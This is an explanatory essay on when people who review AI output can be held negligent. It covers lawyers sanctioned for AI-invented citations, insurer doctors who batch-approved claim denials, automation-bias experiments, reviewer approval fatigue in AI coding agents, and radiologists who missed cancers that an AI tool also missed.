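Lawyers have begun to face malpractice claims involving AI. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports on a survey by the insurance broker EPIC of 13 insurers that together cover more than 80% of the 200 largest American law firms. Seven had seen an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. In earlier surveys, insurers had worried about AI but had not seen claims, the survey's author told Snape. The claims may settle before any court rules on them, and "AI-related" covers more than fake citations. The two kinds of liability are also easily confused, as in Wilson's case. She owes former clients $625,000 for malpractice, but that was for neglecting their dispute with a roofing company and had nothing to do with AI.

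### Supervising lawyers and firms with a policy

Often one lawyer drafts a brief and another signs it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge sanctioned two of them $3,000 but spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Having little time reduced the punishment but did not excuse the breach. A lawyer in that position could also refuse to sign a brief that arrives too late to check.

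Seniority has not protected lawyers from blame. In 2025, an Alabama federal court removed lawyers at the firm Butler Snow from a case over their client's objection. A commentary on Xira reports that the judge was especially scornful of the most senior lawyers, who had tried to deny responsibility.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on generative AI. Such a policy can protect the firm from sanctions even when its lawyers ignore it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The chair of its AI subcommittee filed a brief with invented quotations attributed to real cases. When he learned that the quotations were invented, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500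 personally and did not sanction the firm.

In a malpractice suit, the firm would probably have to pay anyway because it employs the lawyer. The policy would matter more if the client also accused the firm itself of carelessness. Whether anyone enforced it would then be relevant. NexLaw (2026), a legal AI vendor, reports that the large firm Gordon Rees was sanctioned in 2025 and faced a new accusation in 2026 despite a firm-wide policy. After a first incident, a firm can no longer assume that a written rule is enough.

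Some judges now order firms to take the precautions they lacked. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit made the firm certify its filings for two years. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026), a Maine federal judge ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked citations to take a course on generative AI and create clear procedures at her firm, but did not fine her.

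### One citation check under the Hand formula

CourtListener, a free legal database, has a lookup page that takes a citation and opens the case it refers to. Suppose that one lookup takes a minute of a lawyer's time, at $5, and catches 99% of invented cases. Suppose also that one citation in a hundred is invented and that filing it causes $5,000 of harm, mostly the other side's wasted hours and the risk to the client. (The lawyer's fine doesn't count, because it is a penalty and not an injury to someone else.) The lookup then prevents

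1% × $5,000 × 99% = $49.50

of expected harm for $5. Skipping it is negligent by a factor of about ten. The result holds as long as at least one citation in 990 is invented.

The 1% is an assumption and may be too low for older tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those hallucinations include errors other than invented cases, so the figure can't simply replace the 1%.

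Several fake cases in one brief may do little more harm than a single fake case. Even if the $5,000 is the total harm from the whole brief, checking thirty citations costs $150 and prevents nearly $1,300 of expected harm.

As AI systems improve, invented cases might become rarer than one in 990 citations, and looking up each citation by hand would no longer be worth the time. But software can already check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. If that costs 5 cents per citation, it remains worthwhile until fewer than one in 99,000 is invented, so reviewers could still have a duty to check even as the system gets safer.

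The lookup can't show whether a real case supports the argument, which Hicks points out takes a careful read. Suppose reading a case takes 15 minutes, or $75, and catches 70% of misstatements, each of which would cause the same $5,000 of harm. If 3% of citations misstate the case, reading prevents an average of $105 of harm per citation, so the formula requires it. If only 1% do, reading prevents $35 of harm, less than it costs, and the formula doesn't require it. Small changes in the numbers can now change the formula's answer, though professional rules may still require the lawyer to read the case.

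### Insurance doctors who approved denials in batches

Doctors at the health insurer Cigna have faced similar accusations. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's software flagged claims for tests and procedures the company would not pay for given the patient's diagnosis, and that its doctors could reject these claims in batches without opening a patient's file. They denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the software only matched codes, did not use AI and helped pay doctors faster.

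Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But it is less clear that the formula required a full review of every case than that it required checking the citations. One patient's rejected blood test cost $350. If five minutes of a doctor's time costs $20 and would correct 80% of wrong denials, reviewing claims like this one individually is worthwhile only if more than one denial in 14 is wrong. The insurer could estimate that rate by reviewing a random sample. It has less incentive to do so than the bank in *Zapata*, because it keeps the money when a wrong denial stands.

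Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, to go ahead without deciding whether the denials were wrong. The patients rely on federal benefits law and on plan terms that leave decisions about medical necessity to a medical director, so the case does not test negligence. Many patients with insurance through an employer could not sue for negligence. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that federal benefits law blocked two patients from suing under a Texas statute that required insurers to use ordinary care in coverage decisions.

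State legislatures have instead required the review directly. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and any AI tool used must take the patient's own circumstances into account. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who clicks through a batch at 1.2 seconds per case would break the Arizona rule even if every denial were correct.

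### Skipping a check and failing at one

An invented case in a filed brief is strong evidence that nobody looked it up. Suppose a hundred lawyers each receive a draft with one fake case. Ten skip the lookup, and the other ninety do it and catch 99% of the fakes. About eleven fakes get through, ten of them from the lawyers who skipped the check. A judge who assumed that any lawyer who filed a fake case had not checked would be right about 92% of the time.

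Suppose now that a hundred reviewers each get an error that careful people catch only 69% of the time, as in the earlier worked example with a 1% error rate. Ten again approve without looking. The ninety careful reviewers miss about 28 errors, so about 38 get through, only ten of them because someone skipped the review. The same assumption, that a reviewer who let an error through hadn't checked, would now be wrong almost three times out of four.

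The two kinds of case also call for different evidence of breach. A lawyer who never looked up the citation skipped a check that takes a minute, and the plaintiff can prove that it would have worked by doing it in court. A radiologist who examined a scan and missed a tumour has already taken the obvious precaution, so the plaintiff must identify something more that the radiologist should have done, such as looking longer or comparing an earlier scan, and show that it was worth the extra time and effort. If the complaint is that the radiologist's attention slipped for a moment, courts must also decide whether such a slip counts as negligence.

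Some reviewers fall between the two. The Cigna doctors did sign off, and a record of their clicks would show a completed review for every claim. A lawyer can likewise open each cited case, glance at its first page and close it. The judgment should depend on whether the reviewer did the part of the check that could have revealed the error. For a misread case or a missed tumour, a log of what the reviewer opened can't show whether they did.

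## Why do people miss errors in output they are checking?

People can follow software even after looking at evidence that it is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes experiments in which participants opened enough information to see the software's mistake but made the error anyway. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing", and it is one of several reasons reviewers miss errors. Reviewers can overcome some of these causes by trying harder but can do little about others, which matters when someone accuses them of carelessness.

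### Skitka's flight simulator experiments

In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested whether a computer aid makes people less watchful. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

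The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students with only the instruments missed 0.18 (3%). Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because no prompt comes. The aid also gave six prompts that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%), which is called an error of commission. Only one student resisted all six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

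Students who used the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others, because the aid helped them with the 88 events it got right. If every event mattered equally, an airline would be right to install it, even though its pilots would then miss things they would have seen without it.

The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so blind trust doesn't explain these results. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests one cause when there are several, and the usual remedies of training and new procedures don't address them all.

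Professional pilots made the same mistake in simulated flights described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. Although the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a real fire, almost all of them shut down an engine. They then said on a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. If a court asked these pilots how a careful pilot responds to a fire warning, they would give the right answer, but it would be a poor guide to what careful pilots do.

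### Vigilance, rarity, fatigue and lost skill

Skitka's students worked for a little over an hour. In longer monitoring sessions, people also get worse at detecting rare events as time passes, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Researchers measure it by counting detections in successive stretches of the same task. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report an occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

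*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reviewer needs self-control as well as knowledge, the power to intervene and good intentions. It gives the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person can't help losing focus. Even a conscientious person could be useless as a safeguard in that job. The driver of a single self-steering car has a similar problem.

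People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured it in 2005 with simulated baggage screening, changing how many of the images contained a target and keeping the search otherwise the same. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

The earlier worked example assumed that a reviewer's catch rate depended only on the minutes spent, but it also depends on how common errors are. Reviewers are more likely to miss each remaining error when a system is more accurate, though the system can still be safer overall. At the miss rates Wolfe found, people checking a thousand images would miss 35 targets if 500 were present, but only 3 if 10 were present. If those targets were AI errors, a person harmed by one of the 3 would be suing a reviewer who was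 less likely to catch it because the system was so accurate.

Review fatigue is a decline in care or accuracy over many successive reviews. It differs from the vigilance decrement in that the reviewer is busy the whole time. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, get repeated requests for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later put it at 97%.

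The share of dangerous requests a reviewer stops is a better measure of care than the share of all requests they approve. If 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. According to Hyrax, people tested by Anthropic stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat.

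Anthropic published these figures when it announced that the classifier would replace manual approval by default for many users, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people did. The people who reach a fiftieth prompt may also differ from those who stop sooner. Still, a fall of about two-thirds is large, and even the starting rate is low. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and Hyrax infers from this that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. They may instead reject more plans because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

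Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to catch errors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop, and nobody knows whether it lasts. If the loss of skill is real, a doctor can't undo it by concentrating harder.

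### Checking diagnoses and drafts from language models

Checking a language model's diagnosis often requires working out the diagnosis again, whereas Skitka's students could check a prompt by glancing at a gauge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how well doctors do this. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

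Physicians given clean advice chose the right top diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given planted errors in some of their cases. If the errors did not affect their other cases, this second group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The bad advice would then have led them to miss almost a third of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

Doctors are about as vulnerable to bad advice from people as from AI. In an experiment Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Courts already know how to judge a doctor who accepted a colleague's mistaken opinion, and they could start with the same approach when the advice came from AI.

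Pathologists, who examine tissue, have resisted an AI system's errors much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when a clinician can check its output easily, for example by inspecting a region it has marked. Clinicians cannot as easily check fluent prose that ends in a diagnosis or a bare rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and radiologists have followed wrong ratings in large numbers.

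Reviewers can also make good output worse. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave work tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, some of whom used one of 13 language models. Experienced peers graded the results out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people without a model averaged 3.52. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and people who used them scored about 4.3. The strongest models scored 5 to 6 alone, but people who used them also scored about 4.3.

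Merali concludes that people improved the weak drafts but made the strongest ones worse, pulling those back towards their own level, even though a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay. But Merali graded the models' own answers separately and inferred the effect of editing from the difference, so some participants may instead have asked poor questions and received poorer drafts. Either way, a deployer that adds a reviewer to a strong system can't assume the reviewer will improve the result.

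### Catching errors by rejecting more of everything

A reviewer can raise their catch rate by getting better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or simply by rejecting more of both. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who rejects outputs at random scores 0, however many they reject. A reviewer who rejects 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of correct ones scores about 2.

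*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether more explanatory interfaces help people decide when to follow an AI system that is right 75% of the time. The percentages below come from the experiment, and the last two columns are derived from them.

| Interface | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 44% | 32% | 0.31 | 62% |
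| Richer | 35% | 23% | 0.38 | 67% |

The richer interface made people agree with the AI more often but hardly changed their ability to spot its errors. Because the AI was usually right, agreeing more often improved their overall accuracy, but they also accepted more of its wrong advice. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would have made the right choice 75% of the time, more often than either group did. A deployer that measured only overall accuracy would count the new interface as a success, though a person harmed by one of the additional missed errors would have reason to disagree.

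In medicine too, explanations have helped less than hoped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Sánchez's review points out that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction. A persuasive explanation can raise a clinician's trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

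### Does being held accountable raise the catch rate?

One purpose of negligence law is to make people more careful by making them pay damages for carelessness. That works on reviewers only if being held responsible for errors helps them catch more of them.

Skitka's group used a flight simulator to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. According to the summary in *Check the box!*, it did when people were made responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes two related experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was correct, and they made fewer errors. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case the threat of being held accountable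 would do less to make other people check.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* also found a benefit from accountability. Fifty-two students picked out targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more identification errors with the less reliable aid, but not if the researchers had made them accountable.

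The effect of money is smaller when the wrong answer comes from a language model. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose a model that nearly always answered wrongly. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

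Some participants won ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. When the researchers reminded them of this before every question, people with AI consulted it less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People without AI got 27% or 28% right with or without the payments, so the incentive reversed about a third of the drop in accuracy that the AI had caused. In a final version, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it, as it does for most reviewers. The payments then raised the share of correct answers only from 7% to 14%.

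Ten cents is a weaker incentive than the threat of a lawsuit. But distrusting the AI had no downside here, because it was almost always wrong. A reviewer who responded to liability in the same way, by relying less on a system that is right 99% of the time, would catch more errors but also reject many more correct outputs. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people followed an AI when it was wrong, becoming less accurate and more confident. Neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated this pattern.

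A lawsuit is also a more remote prospect than the scoring in these experiments, which participants knew would happen within the hour. A reviewer may approve thousands of outputs a year and hear about few of the errors, and the reviewer's employer may be the one who would pay if an error led to a claim. An employer that audits a sample each week and shows reviewers the errors they missed would come closer to the conditions under which accountability worked.

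How much a reviewer gains from trying harder depends on why they would have missed the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the reviewer can identify them and what the reviewer can then do about them. Effort helps most when the evidence is easy to find but the reviewer hasn't looked, as with a contradicting gauge or an unread citation. The pilots and students who were held accountable verified more, which a person can choose to do.

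Choosing to notice an error is much harder than choosing to look for one. A reviewer who has opened the right record and missed the contradiction has already made the effort, and one whose unaided skill has declined can't restore it on demand. A tired reviewer can try harder for a while, but not for a whole shift. Errors are especially hard to catch when the system fails to give a prompt, because the reviewer then has no reason to check any particular gauge, whereas even a wrong prompt directs attention to one.

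### Training, warnings and judging first

Skitka's second experiment tested several countermeasures to automation bias on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's prompts against the instruments, others learned that they had to, and others learned about the bias and how to avoid it. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every prompt.

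| Training | Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about automation bias | 2.59 |

Learning about the bias cut errors of commission by about a third. The instruction to verify, the on-screen reminder and the second person made no statistically reliable difference. None of the measures reduced errors of omission. An employer's written rule that reviewers "must check all outputs" therefore seems more useful as evidence in court than as a precaution.

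The European Union's AI Act also relies on awareness, requiring developers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the bias also arises from working conditions, which the deployer controls, while this duty falls on the developer. Based on Skitka's results, awareness may also do nothing to reduce the errors people make when the system gives no warning. The 20-hour course didn't fully protect the physicians in Pakistan either, although that trial had no untrained group and so can't show how much the course helped.

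Warnings about particular outputs have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Some physicians saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating that the researchers had derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The traffic light gave them a reason to doubt one answer more than another, which general training can't do. A reviewer can't create such a signal alone, but a deployer may be able to provide one at little cost.

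Reviewers who form their own view before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this order with pathology experts. AI advice improved their performance overall, but the automation bias rate was 7%, counting cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct independent judgment. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, though it appeared to make their effects more severe. Skitka's students followed far more of the wrong prompts they received, 65%, but the tasks and measures differ too much to attribute the gap to the order alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs.

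Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of showing people an AI's suggestion in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it to appear, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI explained its suggestions, but they still accepted some. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a deployer that asks its reviewers which review screen they like may pick the one on which they miss the most errors.

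## How reliably do radiologists catch an AI system's errors?

Radiologists often repeat an AI system's mistakes, and experience protects them only partly. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, though the researchers had only simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

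| Experience | Radiologists | Graded correctly after right advice | Graded correctly after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, chose the wrong mammogram grade more than half the time when the AI's advice was wrong.

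The table compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Good advice presumably raised some of the scores in the third column, so the gaps of 37 to 60 points overstate how much bad advice lowered scores. A wrong grade also doesn't always harm the patient, because neighbouring grades can lead to the same next step. A missed cancer is a more serious error, and later experiments have tested it directly.

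### Cancers that the AI misses

A false-negative suggestion is an AI output that wrongly reports or implies that nothing is there. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026), a study from Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham, examined how such suggestions affect people who read mammograms. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial AI tool. Eye-tracking equipment recorded where they looked.

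The tool scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked any that scored 10 or higher. The researchers chose 60 cases on which the tool was often wrong. Of the 40 cases with cancer, it found the cancer in 26 and missed it in 14. Of the 20 without cancer, it raised a false alarm in 14 and correctly marked nothing in six.

Working alone, the median reader found ten of the 14 cancers that the tool missed (a sensitivity of 71%), but only five or six when using the tool (39%). Of the 14 healthy women whom the tool wrongly flagged, the median reader cleared three when working alone (a specificity of 21%) and five or six when using the tool (39%).

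The readers had the skill to see the cancers that the tool missed, since they had already found most of them without it. If having seen the scans before made any difference, it should have helped them the second time.

Reduced visual search explains only part of the fall in detections. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses when the AI failed to highlight the right area. But AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers took a median of 25 seconds when the tool marked nothing. Over that time, the difference is less than one fixation, which seems too little to account for losing almost half the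 detections. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless, much as people using prescribing software have opened the right information and still made the error.

### Why false alarms did less damage

A mark on a scan, like a wrong prompt in Skitka's flight simulator, shows the reviewer where to look. The radiologist can enlarge the spot, compare it with the other breast and dismiss it if it looks harmless. If the tool misses a cancer, no mark directs the radiologist to it.

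The tool's low scores may also have reassured the readers, even when its marks were false alarms. AuntMinnie reproduces the mammogram of a healthy woman on which the tool marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Without the tool, six of the ten readers would have recalled her for more tests. With it, only two would have.

This suggests that the fall in sensitivity and the rise in specificity have a common cause. With the tool, the readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancer it had missed and fewer of the healthy women it had falsely marked. If they were relying on its low level of suspicion, they were right to do so for the healthy women but wrong for the women with cancer. The false alarms still did some harm, since the median reader recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women.

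Most of these false alarms were on scans that already looked suspicious to people. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, by contrast, the AI's false alarms were mostly on blood vessels that looked normal. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan twice, with and without a commercial AI program, at least four weeks apart. The program raised at least one false alarm on half the scans. The table shows how often the radiologists rated the falsely marked vessels as certainly clear.

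| Experience | Without AI | With AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Only the change among inexperienced readers was statistically reliable. These readers also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of these false findings, compared with nine when they read without AI. Dratsch and colleagues had found a similar pattern in mammography, where inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high. The Nottingham readers' long experience may therefore be another reason why false alarms did them little harm, although it did not prevent them from missing cancers.

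The AI helped the inexperienced readers as well. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

Many of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they trusted that the program was built to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. The experiment didn't test whether that trust was justified. Two said they would feel compelled by the legal risk to order a follow-up for anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it. The researchers estimated that, if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, about one AI finding in nine would be real. At that rate, a radiologist who followed up every mark would order about eight unnecessary follow-ups for each real aneurysm. Courts could encourage this if they treated every wrongly dismissed mark as negligence.

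Radiologists in practice are often sceptical of what an AI system marks. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which covered about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital, an AI tool read mammograms independently alongside two radiologists. The trade outlet DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the first reader was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if the first reader was an AI system rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because it made more false alarms.

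Being sceptical of the AI's marks does not help a radiologist find a cancer that the AI leaves unmarked. The Nottingham team therefore wants developers to reduce false-negative suggestions in particular. Setting the tool to mark fainter signs would do that, but it would also produce more marks. The team's readers took a median of 34 seconds when there were four or more marks, nine seconds longer than when there were none.

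### How far the experiments resemble a hospital

Two-thirds of the Nottingham mammograms showed cancer, whereas ordinary screening finds it in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare (the prevalence effect), radiologists might miss a larger share of cancers in practice than they did in the experiment. The AI was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. People have reason to doubt a tool that errs so often, and they may rely more on one that is nearly always right.

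Other differences could have led radiologists to catch fewer errors in the experiments than they would in practice. No patient's health depended on the answers, and the Nottingham readers had little experience of working with AI. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that their radiologists searched more thoroughly than usual because they were told to look for aneurysms. Sánchez warns against applying the figures from Dratsch and colleagues directly to practice, since the AI system in that study was simulated and wrong far too often.

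The samples are small too. With only ten readers and 14 missed cancers, the true figure for experienced readers could be well above or below 39%. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice makes radiologists less accurate, but a court shouldn't treat their percentages as a particular hospital's miss rate.

### Finding more cancers overall

AI can improve radiologists' average performance while making them worse at detecting the cancers it misses. Jessie Gommers and colleagues tested the average effect in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. According to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), the radiologists were better at telling cancers from normal scans when they had AI support, though neither sensitivity nor specificity clearly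 changed on its own. Eye tracking in the study showed that they also spent more time on regions containing actual lesions and less on the rest of the breast.

Concentrating on the area the AI has marked is efficient when the mark is in the right place. When the cancer is somewhere else, the radiologist gives less attention to the area that needs it most. Gommers said that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal scans. A tool that had missed a cancer may have reassured the Nottingham readers in the same way.

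The best evidence on the overall effect comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists according to its risk score, and marked suspicious findings for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results:

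| | Standard screening | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a trial in which there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could be chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening wasn't worse by more than the margin its researchers had set. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

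In another 2026 trial, summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, no human read the scans that the AI classed as low-risk. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and radiologists did 63.6% less work, but recalls rose by 14.8%. If the AI misses a cancer on one of these unread scans, there is no reviewer to blame, so any negligence claim has to concern the decision to leave such scans unread.

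Detection rises because the AI and the radiologists tend to miss different cancers. UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* reports that an AI tool flagged 90% of the mammograms in which a radiologist had missed or misinterpreted a visible cancer. But an AI can flag a scan without marking the cancer's location correctly. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 interval cancers, found that an AI model marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11.

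An example with 100 cancers shows how the gains and losses can combine. Suppose the AI marks 85 of them, and its marks raise the share of those 85 that a radiologist finds from 74% to 88%. These numbers are assumed. For the 15 that the AI misses, the share found falls from 71% to 39%, which are the Nottingham medians.

| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer | 85 | 63 | 75 |
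| AI misses the cancer | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 81 |

Because of the AI, the radiologist finds 12 more of the cancers it marks and five fewer of those it misses, a net gain of seven. A hospital that looked only at the total would see that gain but not that its radiologists had become much worse at catching the AI's errors, which is a reviewer's job.

### Judging one missed cancer

The hospital in this example was probably right to adopt the AI, since the 12 extra detections count under the Hand formula as well as the five lost ones. A woman whose cancer went undetected can still ask whether the radiologist read her own scan with reasonable care. The trial results don't settle that question, because overall results can be excellent even when one scan was read carelessly.

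Missing a cancer that the AI tool also missed is, on its own, weak evidence against a radiologist. In the Nottingham experiment, the median reader missed 61% of the cancers that the tool had missed, even though the readers were experienced and knew that researchers were recording their eye movements. If the standard is what a competent radiologist does when using such a tool, a radiologist who misses this kind of cancer has done what competent radiologists usually do.

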